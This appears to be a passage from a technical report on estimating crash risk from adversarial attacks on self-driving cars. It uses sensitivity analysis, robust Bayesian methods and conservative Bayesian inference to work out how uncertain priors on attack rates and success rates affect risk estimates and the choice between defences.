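| Harm probability h | 0.03 | 0.003 to 0.3 | 2 |
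| Share of attacks that pass the defence, 1 − d | 0.32 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
| Success probability s | 0.07 | 0.027 to 0.19 | 0.85 |

Each distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the factor follows a normal distribution. This is an approximation that gives h a 0.6% chance of exceeding its maximum possible value of 1, but capping h at 1 would lower the mean of R by only about 6%. However, 1 − d can exceed 1, because some defences help the attacker.

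Multiplying the medians gives a median R of 0.068 injury crashes per billion miles. The 90% range runs from 0.0003 to 15, so its upper end is about 46,000 times its lower end. These figures are this report's own calculations, with s based on measured counts and the other inputs illustrative.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The simplest test is to hold three factors at their medians and move the fourth to each end of its range. In the example, this changes R by a factor of 100 in either direction for λ, 10 for h, about 3 for 1 − d and 2.7 for s. The results are easy to explain because only one factor changes at a time.

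But the test doesn't show what happens when several assumptions are wrong together. If all four factors were at the top of their ranges, R would be about 8,400 times its median. The test can also miss interactions. Suppose a car overlooks a pedestrian only if its camera and lidar both fail, and each fails independently with a probability of 1%. Raising only one of these probabilities to 50% increases the chance of overlooking the pedestrian from 0.01% to 0.5%, but raising both increases it to 25% (own calculation; illustrative inputs).

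Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that about a third changed one input at a time. They consider this adequate only for linear models, in which an input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. The risk figure passes that test once it is written in logarithms:

log R = log λ + log s + log(1 − d) + log h

A driving simulator generally does not pass it.

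The ranking also depends on the ranges the analyst chooses. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) had no data on some accident rates, so they tried several values to see which ones mattered. In their worst run with perception failures alone, the car overlooked one hazard in 1,000, and the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was 0.1%. In the worst run with failures of the driving policy (planning and its safety monitor), that probability was 1.2%. They concluded that the driving policy dominates the risk.

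However, they also describe their perception failure rates as probably very optimistic. Kosari and colleagues cite reported rates above 2%. Accident probability rose roughly in proportion to the perception failure rate, so a 2% failure rate would give about a 2% chance of a serious accident and make perception the largest source of risk (this report's extrapolation from published results). The perception failure rate could be even higher during a successful attack.

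### Shares of the variance

Variance-based analysis changes all the inputs together and calculates how much of the result's variance each one explains. The usual measures are Sobol indices. For an input X and a result Y, the first-order index is:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | X] is the average result when X has a given value and the other inputs vary. The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if somebody found out the true value of X, as *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) explains. The total index also includes the input's interactions with the others. It is 1 minus the share that all the other inputs explain together:

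S_total = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except X]) / Var(Y)

Analysts typically use the first-order index to rank inputs.

Estimating one input's sensitivity index to within 10% can take 10,000 model runs, according to *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014). At an hour per run, as in the stop-sign simulations by Molina-Markham and colleagues, that would take more than a year (own calculation).

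The worked example needs no simulation, because log R is a sum of independent terms and their variances add. The 90% range of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so each variance is proportional to the square of the width in the first table. The squares are 16, 4, 1 and 0.72, which add up to 21.72. Dividing each by the total gives the shares:

- attempt rate: 74%
- harm probability: 18%
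- share of attacks that pass the defence: 5%
- success probability: 3%

With these inputs, more success-rate trials would barely narrow the range for absolute risk. Even if researchers knew s exactly, the upper end of the range for R would still be 38,000 times the lower end, compared with 46,000 times now. Knowing λ exactly would reduce this ratio to about 250 (own calculation; same inputs).

These shares also rely on assumptions. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) notes that Sobol's method assumes independent inputs and that variance-based methods treat variance as a sufficient description of uncertainty. Attempts and success may well be correlated, since a published method can raise both. With a correlation of 0.5 between log λ and log s, the first-order index of s rises from 3% to 32%, because learning s would also reveal something about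 λ. The four indices then total 130%, so they can no longer be read as shares.

The share of variance that λ explains also depends on the scale. If the analyst used R instead of its logarithm, λ alone would explain only 6% of the variance, and interactions would account for nearly all the rest, because a high attempt rate raises R most when the other factors are also high (own calculations; same inputs, illustrative correlation).

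### A narrower range for the attempt rate

The result above might just reflect the very wide range assumed for λ. The next table repeats the calculation with narrower ranges around the same median, keeping the other inputs unchanged (own calculation).

| Width of the 90% range for λ | Share of λ | Share of h | Share of 1 − d | Share of s | Upper end of R's range divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
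| 4 orders of magnitude | 74% | 18% | 5% | 3% | 46,000 |
| 2 orders of magnitude | 41% | 41% | 10% | 7% | 1,300 |
| 1 order of magnitude | 15% | 60% | 15% | 11% | 390 |

With a range of one order of magnitude, the harm probability contributes most instead of the attempt rate, so studying crashes would be more useful than counting attacks. But s contributes least in all three rows, so the conclusion about success-rate trials still holds.

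A more serious objection is that the range for s is too narrow. It comes from a single prior and treats all 30 combinations of attack and car as independent. If they provide only as much information as about seven independent trials, the share of the variance due to s rises to 8% in the original example. The choice of prior has a larger effect. Across the five priors compared earlier, the intervals for s ran from 0.5% to 41%. If that whole span were the 90% range, s would account for 15% of the variance and λ for 65% (own calculation from measured counts and assumed priors). More trials would then help more, but still much less than better information about attackers.

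Estimated ranges for λ may also be too narrow. In *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a guide for aerospace engineers, Britton, Al Hassan and Ring warn that experts asked for a 90% range often give one closer to a 50% range. If the range of four orders of magnitude here were really a 50% range, the 90% range would span almost ten orders of magnitude (own calculation).

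### Strengthening and weakening a prior

Variance shares take the priors as given. Power-scaling tests a prior directly by raising its density to a power α and rescaling it so that the total probability is one again. An α above 1 strengthens the prior, and an α below 1 weakens it. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, give the results for common distributions:

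Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(αa − α + 1, αb − α + 1)

Gamma(a, b) becomes Gamma(αa − α + 1, αb)

An analyst can estimate the effect of each α without rerunning the model by weighting each value θ already drawn from the posterior by p(θ)^(α−1), where p is the prior density. Kallioinen and colleagues recommend values of α close to 1, because the weights become unreliable when the prior changes too much. The table uses larger changes to the prior, whose effects are easy to calculate exactly for a Beta prior. It shows the posterior mean of s after 2 successes in 30 (own calculation; measured counts, assumed priors).

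| Prior | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Sceptical, Beta(1, 99) | 3.7% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Published rate of 51.6%, weighted as 10 trials | 14% | 18% | 24% |

Analysts can scale the likelihood in the same way, which is like changing the amount of data. If the prior and the data move the estimate in opposite directions, they conflict, as in the last row, where doubling the prior raises the estimate to 24% but doubling the data lowers it to 13%. If the posterior responds to the prior but hardly to the likelihood, the data contain little information. Kallioinen and colleagues give the example of researchers who check 100 cases for an event thought to occur about once in 1,000 and find none. Estimates of the attempt rate have the same problem.

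However, power-scaling can miss an important dependence on the prior. It has no effect on a uniform prior, although replacing that prior with the sceptical one cuts the estimate of s to a quarter. It can also miss a problem with λ, for which two Gamma priors gave estimates that differed ninefold after 90 million miles without an attempt. Halving or doubling the strength of Gamma(1, 10) only moves its estimate between 0.0105 and 0.0091 attempts per million miles, which suggests that the prior matters little. The estimate stays far from the 0.0011 given by Gamma(0.1, 1) because Gamma(1, 10) counts as one imagined attempt, and the formula keeps that number at one for every α. Halving the strength of Gamma(0.1, 1), by contrast, raises its estimate more than fivefold, to 0.0061 (own calculation; illustrative data).

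A warning from power-scaling is therefore informative, but the absence of one is little evidence that the risk estimate is robust to the choice of prior. An analyst should also try priors that someone with a different view would defend.

### Why the mean can be far above the median

The median R in the worked example is 0.068 injury crashes per billion miles, but the mean is 14. For a lognormal distribution, where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm:

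mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

In the example σ is 3.26, so the mean is about 200 times the median and close to the upper end of the 90% range. The highest 1% of values account for 83% of the mean. In a simulation with 1,000 draws, the estimated mean would therefore depend mostly on about ten draws and could easily be wrong.

Suppose a second analyst agrees with every median but gives λ a range of two orders of magnitude instead of four, which results in a mean of 0.73 injury crashes per billion miles. Over ten billion miles, the first analyst expects 139 injury crashes and the second expects 7, although both have the same median rate of 0.068 per billion miles (own calculations; same inputs).

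Earthquake engineers faced this problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when two organisations estimated the hazard at nuclear power plants in the central and eastern United States. Their median estimates were broadly similar, but one organisation allowed for more uncertainty and so reported a much higher mean (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026, *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*). One proposed remedy was to multiply the median by a mean-to-median ratio taken from better-studied sites. For attacks on self-driving cars, there is no well-studied equivalent to take such a ratio from.

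A similar gap appears in estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, which also come from multiplying uncertain factors. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) drew each factor at random from published estimates. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median 100, with a 30% chance of a value below one. Multiplying single best guesses would have hidden both the long upper tail and the substantial chance that the number is close to zero.

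*The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* recommends using the mean for decisions if only one figure can be used, because it fits cost-benefit analysis. Means can also be added. Lewis (1985), in *Medians and Means in Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, points out that adding the medians of different accident sequences is incorrect, and the same applies to attack methods. If the risks from posters and lasers were independent and each had the distribution of R in the example, the median of their combined risk would be at least 5.9 times the median of one, not twice (own calculation).

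Britton and colleagues recommend treating an expert's single best guess as the median when setting a prior, which does not conflict with reporting the mean of the result. In their example, an engineer estimates 50 failures per million hours, with a 95th percentile nine times the median. Treating 50 as the median gives a mean of 122, while treating it as the mean gives a median of only 20. When they compared two designs, the choice between median and mean could determine which one looked safer.

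A mean that depends on the most extreme 1% of values is still hard to defend. A reader who sees only "14 crashes per billion miles" might take it for a typical value, but a rate that high has a probability of about 5% in the model. Any report of the mean should also give the median and the range.

### When the attempt rate cancels

The question "how many crashes will attacks cause?" depends heavily on λ. But a manufacturer often needs to know which of two defences works better against a particular attack. If attackers behave the same way in both cases and successful attacks are equally harmful, dividing one risk by the other gives:

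R(A) / R(B) = (1 − d(A)) / (1 − d(B))

The attempt rate, the undefended success rate and the harm probability all cancel in the ratio of two defences' risks. Suppose 3 of 50 attacks get past defence A and 12 of 50 get past defence B. With uniform priors and independent trials, there is about a 99% probability that A is better, and a 90% probability that its risk is roughly 0.1 to 0.7 times B's (own calculation; illustrative data). The priors for λ and h, which made R uncertain by a factor of 46,000, don't affect this comparison. Trials can therefore settle which defence to choose even if they hardly narrow the estimate of absolute risk.

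The attempt rate matters again if the manufacturer has to decide whether a defence is worth its cost. Suppose a defence would halve successful attacks and cost as much, per billion miles, as the harm from one injury crash. The two analysts agree on how well the defence works and on every median. The analyst with the wide range for λ expects it to prevent 7 crashes per billion miles and would buy it, while the analyst with the narrower range expects it to prevent 0.37 and would not (own calculation; illustrative costs).

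Attackers may also respond differently to the two defences. Suppose A lets through 10% of attacks and B lets through 20%, but B is visible and deters 60% of attempts, while A deters none. B then leads to 20% fewer successful attacks than A (own calculation; illustrative inputs). Comparing the defences then requires the ratio of the two attempt rates, though not their absolute level.

If the defences perform differently against different attacks, the mix of attacks matters. Suppose defence A lets through 10% of poster attacks and 60% of laser attacks, while defence B lets through 30% of each. If both attacks are otherwise equally successful and harmful, A is better as long as lasers make up less than 40% of attempts (own calculation; illustrative inputs). An analyst may be able to defend this comparison without knowing the total number of attacks.

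False alarms are another exception, because the harm they cause has to be weighed against the number of attacks stopped. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that improving a car's response in a critical situation commonly increases the risk of false reactions during the rest of the drive.

### What to disclose

Readers can check a risk figure only if they know where its inputs came from. An analyst should therefore state the distribution and range of every prior, and whether it came from a measurement, a converted score or a judgement. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) shows why the source matters. It based its attack model on a hacking competition in which 48 teams tried to attack autonomous driving control systems and all failed. The study set the attack success rate at 3 in 100,000, citing both this result and the assumption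 that complex attacks have exponentially small success rates.

The competition results alone could not support so low a figure. If each team counts as one trial, a uniform prior gives a mean of 2%, more than 600 times as high. Lowering that mean to 3 in 100,000 would take about 33,000 independent failed attempts (own calculation from the measured count). Nearly all of the estimate comes from the assumption, which readers can see because the study states both the count and the reasoning.

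Results under alternative assumptions belong next to the main result. The risk assessment guidance *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001) mentions that even the choice between a beta and a lognormal distribution for one input can change the upper end of the calculated risk. The results for the worked example could be presented as below. These are our own calculations, with s based on measured counts and the other inputs illustrative unless stated.

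| Assumption changed | Median R, per billion miles | Mean R, per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.068 | 14 |
| λ has a range of two orders of magnitude | 0.068 | 0.73 |
| λ has the same 90% range, but its logarithm is uniformly distributed | 0.068 | 4.5 |
| log λ and log s have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.068 | 32 |
| s has the sceptical prior | 0.017 | 3.4 |
| The model also takes into account 271.3 million miles without an attack-related injury crash | 0.035 | 0.31 |

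Three of the changes leave the median the same but move the mean by a factor of between 2 and 19. The last row uses Waymo's measured mileage and assumes that no such crash occurred and that investigators would have recognised one. This halves the median but lowers the mean by a factor of 45, because the very high values of R that dominated the mean would probably have caused crashes by now. An analyst who combines four separate priors without checking the result against the driving record could therefore greatly overstate the expected harm.

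A single estimate can also hide how uncertain it is. When Herd and colleagues estimated how reliably a model detects people, they got the same average of 65% whether they pooled all the data or weighted each driving situation separately. But the second method gave 21 times as much uncertainty, because it included the situations with little data.

Kallioinen and colleagues note that studies using Bayesian methods seldom report a sensitivity analysis. One reason, Saltelli and colleagues suggest, is that an honestly computed range may be inconveniently wide, which can tempt analysts to narrow the inputs until the result looks useful. They recommend checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated the uncertainty of an input. Kallioinen and colleagues similarly warn against repeatedly adjusting a prior until the diagnostic no longer flags a problem. An analyst who changes a prior after seeing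 the results should keep the original prior and its result in the report.

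## Conclusions that hold for every reasonable prior

Some conclusions hold under every reasonable prior. In the earlier example, where 3 of 50 attacks got past defence A and 12 of 50 got past defence B, the probability that A is better is at least 94% under each of the five priors for s (own calculation; illustrative data), although those priors differed widely on s itself. But a critic can always propose a sixth prior, so testing a few does not show that a conclusion holds for all reasonable ones.

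### Replacing one prior with a set

Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines robust Bayesian analysis as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) distinguishes local methods, which look at small changes to one prior, from global methods, which find the lowest and highest posterior value across a set of priors. Power-scaling by a factor close to 1 resembles a local method.

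A common choice for the set is the contamination class, which Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied. It contains every prior of the form:

(1 − w) × π₀ + w × q

Here π₀ is the analyst's best prior, w is the share of doubt about it, and q is any distribution the analyst allows. After 30 failed attacks, a uniform prior gives a 96% probability that s is at most 10%. With w at 10% and no restriction on q, that probability ranges from 84% to 99%. Before the tests, it ranged from 9% to 19%. The tests raised the whole range but also widened it from 10 percentage points to 15 (own calculation, using a measured count and an illustrative w). *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) calls this widening dilation. Analysts can narrow the range by restricting q, for example to distributions with a single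 peak, as Sivaganesan and Berger (1989) did in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*.

The analyst still has to specify a complete prior π₀, even if the evidence supports only one or two statements about s.

### Fixing a single belief

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs only the beliefs an analyst can defend. It then finds the lowest posterior confidence that any prior consistent with them would give. Suppose the only belief is that s is at most ε with probability θ:

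P(s ≤ ε) = θ

Then n independent attacks all fail, which has probability (1 − s)^n. The analyst wants to claim that s is at most p*, a value above ε. The posterior confidence is A / (A + B), where A is the prior probability at or below p*, weighted by the likelihood, and B is the same for values above p*. The lowest confidence follows from moving the prior probability as far as the belief permits:

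1. The share θ must lie between 0 and ε. It adds least to A at ε, where a run of failed attacks is least likely.
2. The remaining 1 − θ must lie above ε. Any part of it between ε and p* would support the claim, so in the worst case all of it lies above p*.
3. Above p*, it adds most to B just above p*, where a run of failed attacks is most likely.

This gives:

lowest confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p*)^n]

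With ε = 0.01, p* = 0.1 and n = 30, the result is 99.4% if θ is 0.9 and 94.6% if θ is 0.5. Each failed attack multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.99 / 0.9, or 1.1. Reaching 95% takes 8 failed attacks if θ is 0.9, 31 if it is 0.5 and 54 if it is 0.1.

The result depends heavily on how far the claim is from the original belief. The table keeps ε at 0.01 (own calculation; illustrative beliefs).

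| Claim | θ = 0.9, 30 failed attacks | θ = 0.5, 30 failed attacks | θ = 0.5, 300 failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| s ≤ 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| s ≤ 1% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| s ≤ 2% | 92% | 58% | 95% |
| s ≤ 5% | 97% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| s ≤ 10% | 99.4% | 94.6% | over 99.9% |

When p* equals ε, the data do not increase confidence in the worst case. The prior may put probability θ exactly at 1% and the rest just above it, and no number of failed attacks can distinguish two values that are practically the same. For a claim below ε, the lowest confidence is zero, because the stated belief allows a prior with no probability there.

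A few successful attacks can drastically reduce the lowest confidence. If the favourable part of the prior allows s to be exactly zero, a single success rules that part out and the lowest confidence drops to zero. The analyst therefore also needs to assume a minimum value for s. With a minimum of 0.1% and θ = 0.9, the 2 successes in 30 from the commercial cars reduce the lowest confidence in s ≤ 10% from 90% to 1.6%. A uniform prior gives 61%. These results are this report's own calculations, based on the measured count and illustrative prior beliefs.

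### Each claim has its own worst prior

Calculating the risk figure R requires the average of s, not the probability that s is below some limit. With ε = 0.01, θ = 0.5 and 30 failed attacks, the highest possible posterior mean is 1.9%. The prior that produces it places the upper half of its probability at about 5%. That prior would give 100% confidence that s is at most 10%, when the true minimum is 94.6%. The worst prior for that claim would give a mean of 1.5%, which is also too optimistic. These figures are this report's own calculations and use illustrative beliefs.

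In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) therefore call the method's conservatism "relative, not absolute". An analyst who reports both a limit on s and a value for R has to calculate them separately.

### Miles without a fatality

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied CBI to ordinary accidents. They asked how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. An earlier study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, had used classical statistics and put the answer at 275 million miles.

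They assigned a prior probability of θ to the car being at least 100 times safer than human drivers. They also assumed that the fatality rate could not be lower than one in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines can fail however good the software is. The table's results for no fatalities come from their study. We calculated the results for one fatality from their formula and inputs.

| Prior | Miles needed, no fatality | Miles needed, one fatality |
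|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 275 million | 435 million |
| CBI, θ = 0.9 | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| CBI, θ = 0.1 | 476 million | 1.96 billion |

The strong belief cuts the required distance by three quarters, so a worst-case method does not always require more evidence than a conventional one. The saving comes from the belief, which needs justification. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) likewise concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify driving fewer test miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, could justify the belief.

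After one fatality, the floor becomes important to the required mileage. Raising it from one in 10¹⁵ miles to one in 10¹² would lower the requirement for θ = 0.9 from 1.56 billion miles to about 920 million (own calculation). Both floors are far too low to check by driving.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to a car that moves to a new city or receives new software. The analyst adds φ, their probability that the new situation is no more dangerous than the old one. After 69 million fatality-free miles in the old city, the car needs no further testing if φ is 1. It needs 19 million miles in the new city if φ is 0.99, and 170 million if φ is 0.8. The last figure exceeds the old city's 69 million because the analyst has no direct belief about the new city's fatality rate.

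### Records that omit the type of failure

The guarantee also depends on what the test records contain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a hazard. The paper compares records that give the type of each failure with records that give only the total number of failures.

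Without any failures, records that distinguished misses from false alarms led to the same confidence as records that only counted failures. After a single failure, the results differed greatly. Suppose the analyst has beliefs only about the total failure rate, and the monitor misses one hazard. Under the worst-case prior, a good monitor may almost never miss hazards, and all its rare failures may be false alarms. The miss is then evidence of a bad monitor, and no number of further successes restores confidence. An analyst who knew only that one failure had occurred would conclude that a finite number of successes is enough to restore it.

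If the analyst can also defend a lower limit for each type of failure, recovery is possible but slow. After about 900 billion correct decisions and one failure, the monitor would need some 10 trillion more correct decisions, roughly 1,000 times as many as the number calculated from the cruder records. When the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the bound for every possible split of the failures between types and using the lowest. Attack tests also leave the types unknown if they count wrong outputs without separating hidden signs from false ones.

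### One failure rate for all driving conditions

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects to a more basic assumption in most of these calculations, that the accident rate is the same for every mile. A mile on an empty motorway is much safer than one in heavy city traffic, so a good record on easy miles can make a car look ready for difficult ones.

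His alternative is a multivariate model with a separate Beta distribution for the accident rate in each driving condition and another distribution for how often each condition occurs. In an invented example with five conditions, a fleet drives 500 miles without an accident, yet the expected accident rate rises from 2.3 to 2.5 per 1,000 miles (own calculation from his inputs). The rate falls within every condition, but the expected share of driving in the most dangerous one increases from 10% to 23%. If the expected mix of conditions had stayed the same, the overall rate would have fallen to 2.0.

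Popov compared this model with CBI and found that CBI was sometimes more optimistic. However, two of his three CBI values are not lower bounds. For the claims that the rate is at most 0.002 and at most 0.003, he placed all of the claim's prior probability at 0.001. The worst case places it at the limit of the claim, which leaves the confidence at its prior value. The table gives the confidence after the 500 accident-free miles, with our correction.

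| Claimed accident rate per mile | CBI, as published | CBI, corrected | Multivariate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.001 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| At most 0.002 | 54% | 41% | 36% |
| At most 0.003 | 93% | 82% | 76% |

The objection still holds after the correction, because the multivariate model still gives the lowest confidence in every row. Salako and Muhammad (2026) reply that CBI guarantees the worst case only for a given statistical model and given evidence. If Popov's CBI calculation had included the driving conditions, its result would have been conservative. This is a sound defence of the theorem, but the analyst must still know which conditions matter.

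Popov's model treats the test miles as evidence of where cars will drive in future, which would be wrong if engineers had deliberately tested in difficult traffic. The second step of his approach, described in Popov (2025), *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, partly avoids this problem. It estimates each car's mix of conditions from that car's driving but takes the accident rates from the whole fleet. Popov also assumes that the rates in different conditions are independent, which he acknowledges may be hard to justify.

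### Why the argument breaks down for attacks

An attacker can choose the driving condition, so Popov's objection applies even more strongly to attacks. To use CBI for a claim about s, an analyst has to accept five premises:

1. The evidence consists of attempted attacks.
2. The tested attacks come from the same distribution as future ones.
3. The success probability stays constant over time.
4. The trials are independent.
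5. Evidence supports the prior belief that s is at most ε with probability θ.

Ordinary driving does not include attempted attacks. If nobody attacks a car in a million miles, that record is equally probable for every value of s, whether 1% or 99%, so the posterior for s equals the prior. A record without attack-related crashes can limit R, but many miles without attacks do not show that an attack would fail.

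Even when the evidence comes from attacks, attackers may later use different ones. With ε = 0.01 and θ = 0.9, the 30 failed runs of an original stop-sign attack would have made an analyst at least 99.4% confident that s was no more than 10%. The redesigned patterns then succeeded in about 70% of runs on average. The formula's answer was correct, but it applied only to the original patterns in the simulated conditions.

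Software updates can change the probability that an attack succeeds, and published attack methods, better printers and more capable image generators will tend to raise it. Unlike attackers, ordinary road hazards do not adapt after a car resists them.

Dependence between trials can undermine the result even if nothing changes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that confidence calculated by assuming independence becomes increasingly optimistic after many tests. Salako and Muhammad (2026) modelled an analyst with some doubt that the trials are independent. The lowest confidence first rose with more failure-free trials, then fell towards zero, because a long run of successes can also mean that the test conditions stayed favourable.

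The prior belief may be the hardest premise to defend. For accidents, a verified safety subsystem or experience with similar vehicles can support it. For attacks, we have no comparable record of cars withstanding determined attackers for years. A safety subsystem could still help justify the belief if it stops the car from doing harm whatever the perception system outputs, but it would need to be tested against attacks aimed at the subsystem.

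### Repairing the premises

An analyst can make the trials representative by narrowing the claim. Zhao and colleagues, in their work on scenario-based testing, distinguish between tests chosen because they look difficult and tests drawn at random from an operational profile, which states how often each situation occurs in use. Tests chosen for difficulty can support an estimate of failure probability only if the analyst knows how much weight to give each kind of situation. For attacks, the analyst could list methods, patterns, places and lighting conditions, assign a weight to each, and draw the tests at random. The result would be a limit on s for that list and those weights.

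An attacker can choose the most successful methods, whatever their weights. With 20 equally weighted methods, an average success rate of 10% could mean that two always work and the rest never do, so testing each method separately is safer. If ε = 0.01 and θ = 0.9 for every method, eight failed attempts per method, 160 in all, would give at least 95% confidence for each method that it succeeds no more than 10% of the time. In the worst case, about one of those 20 claims would still be wrong (own calculation; illustrative beliefs).

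The list does not include new attack methods, so the claim also needs an expiry date. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that somebody develops an attack that makes the tests irrelevant. Confidence of 99.4% would then fall below 95% after three months and to 78% after a year. With a monthly chance of 0.5%, it would take about nine months to fall to 95% (own calculation; illustrative inputs). The monthly chance needs a prior too, but a manufacturer could base it on how often researchers have broken earlier defences.

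Old tests may keep some value after conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car tested in winter and then used in summer. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 from winter raises the lowest confidence in the safety claim from 84% to 90%. The 1,000 winter scenarios have the same effect as only about 120 summer ones.

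For attacks, the corresponding belief φ is that next year's attacks will succeed no more often than this year's. The table applies the 2020 formula of Zhao, Salako and colleagues to the claim that next year's success rate will be at most 10%, with ε = 0.01 and θ = 0.9 for this year's attacks. The calculation is this report's own, and the beliefs are illustrative.

| φ | Before any tests | After 30 failed attacks this year | After 300 failed attacks this year |
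|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 89% | 98% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 85% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 37% | 4% |

A large number of failed attacks eventually lowers confidence in the car's safety under the worst-case prior, unless the analyst is certain that attacks will not improve. That prior includes a bad scenario, in which this year's attacks never work but next year's do, and a favourable one, in which this year's attacks work 1% of the time. A run of 300 failures is much more likely in the bad scenario, so it makes that scenario more probable.

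### Are worst-case priors too pessimistic?

Few people would accept that 300 failed attacks are a reason to trust a car less. The example supports a common objection to CBI, that its worst-case priors are too artificial to guide decisions. They put all their probability on two or three points, and the method selects those points after seeing the data. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2015), Owhadi and Scovel argue that robustness and learning conflict to some degree. Strong constraints on how probable the data can be make the result stable but prevent learning, while weaker constraints allow learning but can make the result very unstable. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) adds that the same kind of analysis can look robust when the set of priors has only a few adjustable parameters and brittle when the set is defined by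 fixing only a few features of the prior, as it is in CBI.

Rejecting a car or a defence also has drawbacks. A manufacturer that refuses every defence that lacks a strong worst-case guarantee may leave its cars with no defence.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) answer that the extreme priors show what the stated evidence fails to rule out, not what the analyst believes. As the analyst adds defensible beliefs, the set of priors shrinks, and the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis. In the example with φ = 0.9 and 300 failed attacks, the lowest confidence rises from 28% to 64% if the analyst can also justify a floor of 0.5% for this year's success rate (own calculation; illustrative beliefs). The analyst can thus use the implausible result to identify a missing belief, then look for evidence to support it.

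Using the worst-case estimate over the set of priors works best when the decision is whether to accept a safety claim and a wrong acceptance would be much worse than a wrong rejection. It is less convincing when a manufacturer has to choose between two defences, because both choices carry risk and using the worst case for only one would bias the comparison. The manufacturer should instead calculate how the difference in risk between the two defences ranges across the set of priors. If the same defence is better at both ends of that range, the choice of prior within the set does not affect the decision. If a different defence is better at each end, the manufacturer needs more trials or an additional assumption it can justify.
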